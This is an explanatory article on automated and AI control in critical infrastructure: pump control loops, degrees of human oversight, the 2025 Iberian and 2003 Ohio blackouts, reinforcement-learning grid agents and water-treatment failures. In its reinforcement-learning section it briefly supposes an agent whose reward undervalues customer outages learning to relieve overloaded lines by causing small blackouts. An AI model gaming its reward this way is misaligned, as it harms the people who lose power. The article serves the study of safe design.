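# AI that acts on its own in critical infrastructure: grids, water, air traffic, rail and other life-or-death systems

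## What is independent-action AI in critical infrastructure?

Independent-action AI in critical infrastructure is software that makes decisions in systems such as power, water and transport, and carries them out in the physical world without a person approving them first. Machines such as water pumps have acted this way for decades, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote.

Hydraulic Institute's *Enhancing Efficiency in Water Distribution* (2026), a case study from the pump industry, describes a site with two 15-kilowatt pumps, one running and one on standby. The running pump used to work at full load all day while a relief valve sent the surplus water back to the tank. Engineers then put a pressure sensor in the main and connected it to a variable-speed drive, which slows the pump when demand drops and speeds it up when demand rises. Electricity use fell from 134 to 16 megawatt-hours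 a year, and the change paid for itself in six months. The drive adjusts the pump's speed without human approval, and the system does not learn from data.

Engineers call this a control loop. The sensor measures the pressure in the main. The controller compares that reading with the target pressure, called the set point, and calculates a new pump speed. The actuator, here the motor and its drive, turns the pump at that speed. A human operator chooses the set point and watches the readings on a screen. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same parts in its 2023 guide to securing industrial control equipment and gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

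A common rule for the controller is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). It starts from the error *e*, which is the set point minus the measured pressure, and computes:

speed command = Kp × *e* + Ki × (*e* added up over time) + Kd × (how fast *e* is changing)

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to a gap that persists, and the third damps the swings. An engineer tunes the three constants on site, and anyone can work out what the controller will do from those constants, the set point and the recent readings. Loops can also be nested, so that a slow outer loop picks the pressure for each hour while a fast inner loop holds it. The outer loop is probably the easiest place to add learned software, because the old controller can stay in place.

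### From the pump to the business network

US policy defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would seriously affect national security, the economy, or public health or safety. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* traces this policy to Presidential Policy Directive 21. A pump on a town's only water main would qualify, but the same pump feeding a car wash would not. NIST lists 16 American sectors, including dams, energy, transport and financial services. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) counts 11 in the European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities.

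Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Operators often cannot reboot a malfunctioning controller as they would an office computer, because the process it runs cannot stop. NIST estimates that OT components last 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment, so operators tend to add new AI to old machinery.

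Engineers usually describe the layers of an industrial site with the Purdue Model, which sorts computers by their distance from the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, used it in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT to show which kinds of AI belong at each level. The table below uses their levels and adds what each would contain at a town's pumping station.

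| Purdue level | At the pumping station | AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure sensor, motor, valves | Mostly a source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The controller that sets pump speed | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory systems | The operator's screen and alarms | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
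| 3: site-wide systems | Records and maintenance planning for the whole works | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, purchasing, company-wide analysis | Large language models and AI agents, for workflow, analysis and threat detection |

The agencies' list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it can't be read as a count of actual uses. It still shows a fairly clear pattern, with models that predict numbers or flag anomalies used close to the machinery and language models used in the office, often on data exported from the site.

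But an AI system can affect levels of this scheme other than the one where it runs. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, previewed a platform in late 2026 whose agents draft changes to controller programs. Engineers review the changes and test them in simulation before use, according to iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas*. The agent may run on an engineer's workstation, but the code it drafts ends up on controllers at level 1.

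### Rules, training and agents

Rule-based automation follows logic that engineers wrote, such as the PID formula or a program in ladder logic, a controller language that looks like a wiring diagram. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, a neural network trained on three years of water demand data might learn to raise the pressure shortly before the morning peak. An AI agent is software, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent told to cut the station's electricity bill could read the logs, look up the tariff, draft a new pumping schedule and, if it had access, send the schedule to the controllers.

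CISA and ASD's ACSC count ladder logic as AI in the broad sense, but they aim their guidance at machine learning, language models and agents because these raise harder safety questions. A claim that "AI" runs a plant can therefore refer to ladder logic that a technician wrote in the 1990s. PID controllers have no built-in randomness, but the agencies point out that developers usually add some to language models, so the same input can produce different outputs.

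Most infrastructure that acts alone today appears to be rule-based, though the evidence is indirect. Nearly all the AI uses that the agencies list near the machinery involve predicting, detecting or recommending, and only a few involve local control. According to TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment*, existing industrial automation is engineered around defined tasks and controls, while agents mostly coordinate the work around it and few are in production. A 2026 survey by the equipment maker Honeywell, reported in Trend's *Honeywell*, found that 23% of respondents had autonomous or agentic threat detection in OT. That is a vendor's figure, and it covers network security rather than control of physical equipment.

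*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sounds more urgent. It says AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid and keeping transport safe, and predicts that people will have fewer chances to step in. Both accounts can be right, because a system can depend on AI that doesn't control it. If a water company schedules its pumps around a machine-learning model's forecast, a bad forecast affects the water main even though the model never operates a pump.

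Accidents in rule-based systems are still relevant to AI because much of what goes wrong lies outside the controller's logic. NIST describes a scenario in which a utility loses the microwave link to its control system, a large generator drops offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that stops water treatment and refineries. None of these steps involves a learned system, and replacing the controllers with neural networks would not change the link, the generator or water treatment's dependence on power.

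The lesson partly applies even when the logic is at fault. Suppose the town's water main bursts. Pressure falls, the PID rule speeds up the pump, and more water pours out of the break. The controller is following a rule that its designers wrote for a different situation. A learned controller whose training data contained no bursts might do the same thing, or something nobody predicted. This mismatch between training conditions and conditions in use is called distribution shift. Sharma and Pursiainen argue more broadly that designers typically build AI for uncertainty that statistics can represent, while infrastructure crises tend to involve surprises and cascades that fall outside the model.

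We can't use ladder logic's decades of good service to estimate how often a neural network will err. Investigators can also read ladder logic line by line after an accident, whereas CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a learned model's reasoning may be hard to reconstruct, which makes errors harder to diagnose and correct.

### Four degrees of independence

How much a system may do without being asked does not depend on how it acquired its behaviour. The pump in the case study is very simple automation that acts entirely alone, while a very capable language model that only writes memos has no independence.

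Suppose that a water company adds a learned system to the pumping station to choose the set point. The company could give it any of four degrees of independence:

- It advises. At five in the morning a message suggests raising the pressure from 4 to 4.5 bar. The operator types in the new value or ignores the message, and the software has no connection to the pump.
- It acts after approval. The software prepares the command, and the command goes out only when the operator presses a button.
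- It acts unless vetoed. The software announces that the pressure will rise in two minutes. If the operator does nothing, it rises.
- It acts alone. The software changes the set point and records the change, and the operator may learn of it from the log.

A person who must approve each action is "in the loop". A person who watches and can stop the system is "on the loop". If the operator is away when the AI tries to raise the pressure, the pressure stays the same when approval is required but rises when the operator only has a veto. Sharma and Pursiainen treat this as the crucial distinction among their four modes of oversight: fully automated operation, on the loop, in the loop, and "in command", where people set the goals and limits within which the AI operates. They would allow full automation for balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds, but would require approval for restoring service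 after a failure, where a mistake could do serious harm.

They also expect one system to use several modes at once, as the pumping station would. The PID controller would keep adjusting the motor speed on its own, many times a minute, while a change of set point would need a person's approval. Calling a whole station "autonomous" is therefore rarely informative. It is more useful to ask which actions go ahead without approval, and within what limits.

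Vendors do not always make clear how independently their systems act. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced industrial agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while keeping staff in control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Recommending is the lowest degree of independence, but initiating could mean any of the three higher degrees, and a buyer would need to know which.

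CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to keep a way to switch back to conventional automation or manual control. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. There is separate evidence on whether a person in the loop catches errors in practice.

### Time to harm, and whether stopping is safe

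Suppose the pressure sensor fails and reads zero. The controller computes a large error and runs the pump at full speed, so the real pressure climbs. Process safety time is the time between a failure like this and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes.

Formal definitions of process safety time vary slightly. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, follows part 2 of IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety (making control and protection equipment act correctly when people could be hurt). In that definition, the period ends at the hazardous event. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes part 4 of the same standard, in which the period ends earlier, when the protective action has to be complete. The difference can matter if a valve takes eight seconds to close. On a 2025 podcast by the consultancy Kenexis, a member of the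 committee for the related process-industry standard called the concept confusing and said that people often use it wrongly.

In the plain sense, from failure to harm, the condition for a successful rescue is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < process safety time

Suppose the pipe would burst 40 seconds after the sensor fails. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of how often a control centre might collect readings from its remote sites. With readings every 60 seconds, the operator may not see the first bad one until after the pipe has burst, unless the station sends an alarm. With readings every 5 seconds, the operator would have about 35 seconds to notice the zero, realise that the sensor is wrong (a burst main would also show lost pressure) and stop the pump. A veto would be useless in the first case and might come too late in the second. A separate pressure switch beside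 the pump could stop the motor in well under a second.

That switch is a small protection system, which is separate equipment that acts automatically when a limit is crossed. It is meant to reach a safe state, a condition that stops the harm. Chemical plants and refineries use larger versions, called safety instrumented systems, with their own sensors, logic and valves. NIST notes that these are often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a fault in one does not disable the other. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) sets the requirements for such equipment, so that people can trust it to "achieve or maintain a safe state of the process".

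The safe state for a spinning motor is typically to stop, "unless it's a flying airplane", as Analog Devices put it. A train in trouble can usually brake and stand still while people work out what happened. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so its controls must keep working during a fault. A water pump can stop for a while. Switching it off protects the pipe but eventually leaves the town without water, which is one reason to keep a second pump on standby. Restarting a pump also carries risks. The manufacturer ABB warns in an older guide to pipeline stations that a careless start can overload the motor or send a high-pressure shock wave down the line.

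For any system that acts on its own, from a railway signal to a weapon, it therefore matters whether a person can step in before harm occurs and whether there is a condition in which the system can safely stop.

Where people have time to step in and the system can stop safely, approval or veto can work, and a mistake by the AI may cause little more than a delay. Where people are too slow but stopping is safe, a simple automatic device can shut the system down, and how capable the main controller is matters less. Where there is time but no safe way to stop, someone has to be able to take over and keep the system running, which requires practice as well as a switch for taking control. The hardest systems have neither enough time nor a safe way to stop. Sharma and Pursiainen cite cascading electrical failures, which people are physically too slow to act on. Turning the power off everywhere is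 no safe alternative, because that is the harm grid operators are trying to prevent.

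## How fast does an electrical grid have to decide?

Some decisions on an electrical grid must be made in less than a second, while others can wait minutes or hours. Rule-based equipment makes nearly all the fast ones, because no person could read the instruments in time. Learned systems mostly do slower work, such as forecasting demand or advising control-room staff.

A grid has to react quickly because power lines store almost no energy, so at every moment power stations and batteries have to supply what customers are using. If a large power station suddenly disconnects, the generators still running make up the missing power from the energy of their own rotation, which slows them down. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which should be 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when there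 is too much power. If it strays too far, generators disconnect to protect their turbines, and in a shortage each disconnection makes the shortage worse.

### How much time the spinning machines give

The inertia constant measures how much energy the spinning machines hold. It is the stored energy divided by the system's rated power, and its unit is the second. A constant of 4 seconds means that the machines could supply the system's full rated power for 4 seconds from their motion alone. The speed of the first fall in frequency follows from it:

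initial rate of frequency change = lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

If a 30-gigawatt (GW), 50 Hz system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds lost 2 GW of generation, its frequency would start falling at 2 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.42 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would fall by 1 Hz in about 2.4 seconds. The denominator includes a 2 because the energy of a spinning object depends on the square of its speed. Slowing from 50 to 49 Hz releases about 4% of the stored energy, enough to cover the missing 2 GW for those 2.4 seconds.

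With half the inertia, the same fall takes 1.2 seconds. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and don't normally add inertia, so grids that replace older power stations with them tend to have less time to react. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) puts the inertia of the Spanish and Portuguese system at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds when it collapsed in April 2025. With those values, the fall in the example would take 1.3 to 1.6 seconds.

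Several layers of response share the work. The times below are typical, and they vary between grids.

| Response | What happens | Time | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | A relay disconnects a faulty line, transformer or generator | Often a tenth of a second or less, unless engineers set a delay | No |
| Automatic load shedding | Relays cut off blocks of customers when frequency falls past a set limit | A fraction of a second after the limit | No |
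| Primary frequency control | Power stations and batteries change output in proportion to the frequency error | Seconds | No |
| Secondary frequency control | A central controller adjusts selected plants to bring the frequency back to normal | Up to several minutes | No |
| Operator dispatch | Staff start plants, change exports or switch equipment | Minutes or longer | Yes |

European rules require primary control to start within 2 seconds and allow up to 30 seconds for the full response, according to engineers at the German university FAU (2025). In the example, frequency could fall by about 0.8 Hz before primary control had to start. Less than half a second later, it would reach 49 Hz, where European load shedding generally begins. The continental European grid is many times larger than the 30 GW grid in the example, so the same loss would barely move its frequency. The danger grows when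 part of a grid breaks away and has to balance its own supply and demand.

Grids also have to control voltage, which depends heavily on reactive power. Reactive power moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work, and engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage can be far too high in one province and normal in the next.

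### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Excess voltage caused the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the first European blackout of this kind and finds no single root cause. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators, and its two leaders from Austrian and Hungarian operators that the blackout had not affected.

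In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing across the grid. Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol that included reconnecting lines and cutting exports. The swings died down, but the voltage rose because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they consume. Staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage had been low during the swings.

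Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor. They absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. When large plants reduced output by about 500 megawatts (MW) after 12:32, they stopped absorbing about 100 MVAr, as Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate for a typical setting. The last minute and a half then went as follows, according to ENTSO-E's panel and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

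- **12:32:00:** Voltages began to climb at many points in Spain.
- **12:32:57:** An overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada. The grid lost 355 MW of generation.
- **12:33:16:** Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, taking away another 727 MW.
- **12:33:17 to 12:33:18:** A further 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnected across several provinces.
- **12:33:19:** Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and frequency dropped.
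- **12:33:21:** Relays opened the alternating-current lines to France.
- **12:33:24:** The direct-current link to France, the last connection, went down.

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose at neighbouring plants, and relays disconnected those plants too. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) puts the rise over the 19 seconds before the Badajoz disconnections at about 0.9 kilovolts (kV) per second. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on lines where Portugal's limit was 420 kV, and some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV. At 0.9 kV per second, the voltage would cross the 15 kV gap between the two countries' limits in about 17 seconds.

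About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The rest could have helped, but staff had to connect it by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusted itself, such as generators with automatic voltage control, could have limited the voltage rise in that time.

People had also made slower decisions that mattered. A power station in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and another unit ran in its place overnight. The next morning, the Spanish operator ran security checks and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report. The operator had hours to make that decision, but the checks gave no sign of the coming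 blackout.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed and still failed. Frequency had fallen to 48 Hz by 12:33:21, according to EPRI (2025), an American power research institute, and relays began to disconnect customers. Disconnecting customers is the right response to a shortage of power, but their equipment and the lines feeding them also help hold voltage down, so disconnecting them can push an excessive voltage higher. The pump controller in the burst-main example similarly sends out more water by following its rule.

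The role of inertia is less clear. *Rethinking the green power grid* argues that low inertia makes a grid more vulnerable once frequency starts to fall. But Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the European grid. Both can be true, because more spinning machines would slow a fall in frequency but would not necessarily stop relays from disconnecting plants when voltage is too high.

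Many of the decisions that spread the blackout were thus automatic, and each protected one piece of equipment. Some relays were set to trip below the voltages their plants were supposed to withstand, or to trip without a delay. At least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The panel recommends automatic switching for reactors, voltage control by generators and corrected relay settings. It considers these solutions already technically feasible, and none of them requires new AI. A learned controller might help to coordinate this equipment, but during the blackout a simple controller that acted within a second would have been more useful than a sophisticated AI advising a person who needed minutes to respond.

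### Ohio, August 2003

Operators had far more time in the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had a program that displayed and sounded alarms when something went wrong on the grid. It stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and nobody in the control room noticed. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the fault was in software that had grown to four million lines of code. Two parts of the program could change the same data at the same time, and when they did, the alarm process got stuck in a loop.

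Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Without alarms, the operators still believed their system was in reasonable shape, even as other companies called to report signs of trouble. Just before 4:06, the overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnected. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* describes this as the trigger of the wider cascade, because it closed the main path for power from eastern into northern Ohio and overloaded lines in neighbouring areas. Within about seven minutes, the blackout had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving some 50 million people without power.

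Almost two hours passed between the failure of the alarms and the point at which events moved too fast for people to respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports the official inquiry's conclusion that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. That would have meant deliberately cutting off customers while the screens showed nothing unusual. An operator is unlikely to do that without strong evidence, which the alarms would have provided.

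Accounts of the blackout differ in how much they blame the software. The inquiry's interim report said software failure "may have contributed significantly", according to IT World Canada. But *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American reliability organisation, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by the people and organisations responsible, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) likewise calls the blackout preventable and gives priority to mandatory reliability rules with penalties.

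NERC is right that a utility should be able to survive the loss of an alarm program. But operators may not notice the loss, because a failed alarm system can look the same as one with nothing to report. AI that advises operators can also fail unnoticed, for example by continuing to display a reassuring assessment after its data feed has frozen. Operators need a separate signal that the AI is running and that its data is current.

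### How many people die in a blackout?

Researchers usually estimate deaths from a blackout by comparing the number of people who died with the number expected for the season. This method counts people whose death certificates don't mention electricity, but in a short blackout it's hard to separate the extra deaths from ordinary variation.

Spain's official death toll from the Iberian blackout is seven. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, published in Nature Communications in July 2026, estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300, and finds no increase in Portugal. The increase mostly appeared one or two days after the blackout, which could reflect late reporting or delayed effects on health. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025)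 had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, but its interval ran from −35 to 330, so the data were also consistent with no increase. Its estimate for people aged 65 to 84 was more precise, at 94 excess deaths with an interval of 63 to 125.

The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites an estimate of about 90 excess deaths during the 2003 blackout in New York City, a rise of 28%. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and other deaths rose by about a quarter. Possible reasons include stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and heat. Blackouts can also kill people who depend on ventilators or oxygen equipment at home, and people who run a generator indoors can die of carbon monoxide poisoning.

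After Hurricane Irma, Florida nursing-home residents whose homes lost power had about 25% higher odds of dying within seven days than residents whose homes kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. The storm may also have done more damage of other kinds to the homes that lost power, so the outage doesn't necessarily account for the whole difference. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, by contrast, found that an outage around Tokyo had little effect on mortality.

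These figures suggest that a large blackout can kill dozens or hundreds of people even in a rich country and in mild weather, as in Spain. They don't give a fixed number of deaths per megawatt. The toll probably depends largely on the weather, how long the outage lasts and who loses power. Engineers partly determine who loses power when they choose in advance which districts automatic load shedding will disconnect.

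### What learned systems do on the grid now

Machine learning has mainly entered the grid through forecasting and advice. A forecasting model uses weather, the time of day and past consumption to predict demand or the output of wind and solar plants. Staff use the forecast to help decide how many power stations to schedule and how much reserve to hold. If the model underestimates the evening peak by 2 GW, the error has no immediate effect, but hours later the grid may have too little reserve to cover the loss of a large plant.

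Another use is contingency screening. Operators try to run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single component, a rule called N−1. Their software simulates each loss in turn and checks whether other lines would overload. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses but almost 50 million possible pairs. A neural network trained on earlier simulations can estimate the results quickly and send the worst-looking cases to the exact simulator. If the network wrongly ranks a dangerous case as harmless, the exact simulator may never be run on it.

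The Iberian system had passed its N−1 calculations through the morning of the blackout, according to Digital Substation. Albustami and Taha explain that standard real-time checks cover steady-state power flows and transmission voltages but not the relays inside power plants. A neural network trained to imitate those checks would run faster but would probably miss the relays too. Albustami and Taha propose a physics-based method that calculates the voltage at each relay over the short period in which it could trip. In simulations on four benchmark grids and on a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that set off a second disconnection in that period. These results are promising, but they come from simulations and rely on relay data that real operators often lack.

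Operators sounded cautious about AI in 2024. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, wrote after trials that AI had enormous potential that would take time to realize. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), based on a survey of 110 experts, concluded that grid operators needed to change their research and development if AI was to advance faster without lowering testing and safety standards.

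ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning for forecasting and for giving operators real-time recommendations. Utility Dive reports growing interest among utility executives, some of whom had been sceptical five years earlier. Interest and white papers are weak evidence of how widely control rooms use these tools, but they are consistent with the uses listed in the CISA and ASD guidance, in which software predicts or recommends and a person acts.

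### Can a machine learn to run the grid?

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it trains a program to choose actions. The program, which researchers call an agent (it need not involve a language model), learns by trial and error, almost always in a simulator. At each step it receives the state of the grid, such as the load on every line, the output of every generator and the positions of the switches. It picks an action, and the simulator calculates the new state and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase the expected total:

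total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, often close to 1, and it determines how much the agent weighs later rewards against immediate ones.

Suppose a storm takes out a line, and the load on a neighbouring line rises to 105% of its capacity. The agent might lower the output of one power station and raise another's. It might also change how lines connect inside a substation, so that power takes a different route and the load on the overloaded line drops to 90%. The reward could be higher when lines have spare capacity, lower when the action costs money, and very low if customers lose power. Someone has to choose how much each factor counts, and if the penalty for disconnecting customers is too small, the agent may learn to relieve overloaded lines by causing small blackouts.

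Rearranging a substation's connections is cheap, but there are many ways to do it. A substation with ten connections and two bars to attach them to has 2⁹, or 512, distinct arrangements, and a grid has hundreds of substations. People usually consider only a few familiar arrangements, so machine learning may have an advantage here.

In 2019, the French grid operator RTE began a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Agents had to keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks at a time, in five-minute steps, while demand changed and lines went out of service. Some later rounds added an opponent that attacked lines, or a growing share of renewable power. Good agents kept the grid running in many situations where doing nothing led to a blackout, often by rearranging connections inside substations, but winners of the 2020 contests still failed some of the test scenarios.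 Strong entries tended to combine learning with hand-written rules and to test an action in a simulator before taking it. A 2021 round asked agents to raise an alarm when they expected to fail, so that a human operator could take over.

These agents act in five-minute steps, which is the pace of a control room, so they would replace or advise dispatchers but would not replace the relays. The contest simulator also calculates a series of steady states, so it doesn't reproduce the sub-second voltage changes that spread the Iberian cascade of 28 April 2025. An agent could therefore get a perfect score in the contest without any useful experience of that kind of failure.

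Other researchers have worked on emergency control. A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists a project called HADREC (high-performance adaptive deep-reinforcement-learning-based real-time emergency control). In such projects, an agent typically learns how much load to disconnect, and where, in the seconds after a fault. It could in principle disconnect fewer customers than a fixed scheme by responding to the particular fault. But it would replace fixed rules that engineers can read in advance, in a layer of protection that has to work when everything else has failed.

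Chinese researchers reported in 2020 that they had connected a reinforcement-learning prototype to the control centre of Jiangsu province's grid company. It read the state of the grid every five minutes and suggested ways to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. This tested the prototype on real data, but making suggestions is the lowest of the four degrees of independence. No transmission operator appears to have published an account of an agent like this switching live high-voltage equipment without approval.

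Such an agent would also be hard to test on a real grid. Operators cannot cause blackouts to give it practice, and real cascades are rare and differ from one another. It would have to practice for them in a simulator, whose engineers would have to anticipate what could go wrong. In Spain, grid operators could not see many of the rooftop solar systems that disconnected during the final minutes, so a simulator built on the operators' data would have left those systems out.

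## How can a wrong decision in a water system reach people?

A wrong decision in a water system usually reaches people through the water they drink, hours or days later. A treatment plant may add too little chlorine to kill bacteria, or too much of a corrosive chemical, and the water can still look normal at the tap. Contamination is therefore harder to notice than a blackout, and people may keep drinking the water until some of them fall ill.

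For example, a plant might take its water from a river, using intake pumps that speed up or slow down depending on the level in its tanks. The plant first adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so that filters can catch it. The right dose depends largely on how cloudy the water is (its turbidity), and heavy rain can change that within hours. A wrong dose can clog the filters, according to Alberta Innovates, a Canadian research funder. A controller also decides when to backwash the filters, which means cleaning them by pushing water backwards through them.

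Next the plant adds chlorine to kill germs, and often sodium hydroxide (lye) to make the water less acidic. The treated water collects in a tank, and pumps send it to water towers and customers. Level sensors start those pumps when a tower runs low and stop them when it is full, while control loops keep the pressure in the mains steady.

### How long does a plant have to catch a wrong dose?

Suppose the plant treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L), which is the same as 2 grams per cubic metre. The dosing pump has to deliver:

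chlorine feed = flow × dose = 100 × 2 = 200 grams an hour

Someone types 20 instead of 2, and the pump starts to deliver 2 kilograms an hour. The water passes through a 600 cubic metre tank and then takes two hours to travel through a pipe to the first customer.

time to first customer = tank volume / flow + time in the pipe = 600 / 100 + 2 = 8 hours

That assumes that water leaves the tank in the order it came in. If the tank mixes completely, a little of the overdosed water leaves almost immediately, and the concentration at the outlet after *t* hours is:

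concentration = 20 − 18 × e^(−*t*/6)

The chlorine level passes 4 mg/L, the US limit for the yearly average, after about 42 minutes. The first customer then gets water above that level after 2 hours and 42 minutes. Real tanks fall somewhere between the two cases, and engineers often add internal walls to keep water from flowing straight to the outlet.

An instrument at the tank outlet taking readings every few minutes would give staff about two hours to act. A person who takes one sample a day would probably find the overdose too late. Staff would also have to do more than correct the dose, because the tank and the pipe would already contain overdosed water. They would have to close the outlet and flush the pipe while the town used the water in its towers.

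If the dosing pump stopped instead, the chlorine in the mixed tank would take more than eight hours to fall from 2 to 0.5 mg/L, assuming none of it reacted with the water. Because chlorine does react, it can run out much sooner in dirty water.

### Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000

In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure entered the drinking water of Walkerton, a Canadian town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) traced most or all of the contamination to Well 5, a shallow well that the bacteria reached after five days of heavy rain.

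The chlorine that remains after reacting with bacteria and other organic matter is called the residual:

residual = dose − chlorine used up by the water

Ontario required a chlorine residual of 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes. If a well gets 1 mg/L of chlorine and its water uses up 0.3 mg/L, the residual is 0.7 mg/L. If manure raises the water's chlorine demand above 1 mg/L, the residual is zero, even though the pump is dosing as set. Walkerton's operators routinely used too little chlorine, but O'Connor found that the contamination would very likely have overwhelmed even the dose that normally gave the required residual. A fixed dose was not enough, so someone or something had to measure the residual.

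Staff were supposed to measure the chlorine in the water every day. They didn't on 13, 14 or 15 May, and for more than 20 years they had been writing invented readings in the log on most days. By the time a laboratory reported bacteria in the water on 17 May, people had been drinking it for days, partly because a test for bacteria takes at least 24 hours. The general manager then hid the results from health officials, who issued a boil-water notice on 21 May, about nine days after the contamination began. O'Connor estimates that a notice on 19 May would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

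He also concludes that daily measurements would very likely have made the outbreak much smaller, and that continuous monitors for chlorine and turbidity would have prevented it. This assumes that the monitors would have had an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, because nobody staffed Well 5 around the clock and the town had two other wells. But shutting off Well 5 would have been safe only if the replacement water was treated, and staff ran Well 7 without chlorination for two periods that month. The Walkerton Inquiry later recommended continuous monitoring and alarms for every municipal water provider in Ontario, with automatic shut-off where needed.

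### Pressure surges and the Taum Sauk reservoir

Water can also do damage within seconds. When a pump or valve suddenly stops the flow in a long pipe, the moving water piles up behind the stoppage and sends a pressure wave along the pipe. For a sudden stop:

pressure rise = water density × wave speed × change in flow speed

A wrong command that suddenly slows the water in a pipe by 1 metre per second raises the pressure by 10 bar, assuming a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second. That could burst an old main that normally runs at 4 bar. In a 2-kilometre pipe, the pressure wave returns in about four seconds, so a person has no time to step in. A sudden drop in pressure can also suck dirty groundwater in through leaks, which may make people ill days later.

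An overfilled reservoir can fail before anyone notices. The upper reservoir at Taum Sauk in Missouri stored water for a hydroelectric plant rather than for drinking, but its pumps depended on level readings, as a water tower's do. It had no spillway to carry away excess water. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled it, the wall gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed most of a state park and injured five people, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History*.

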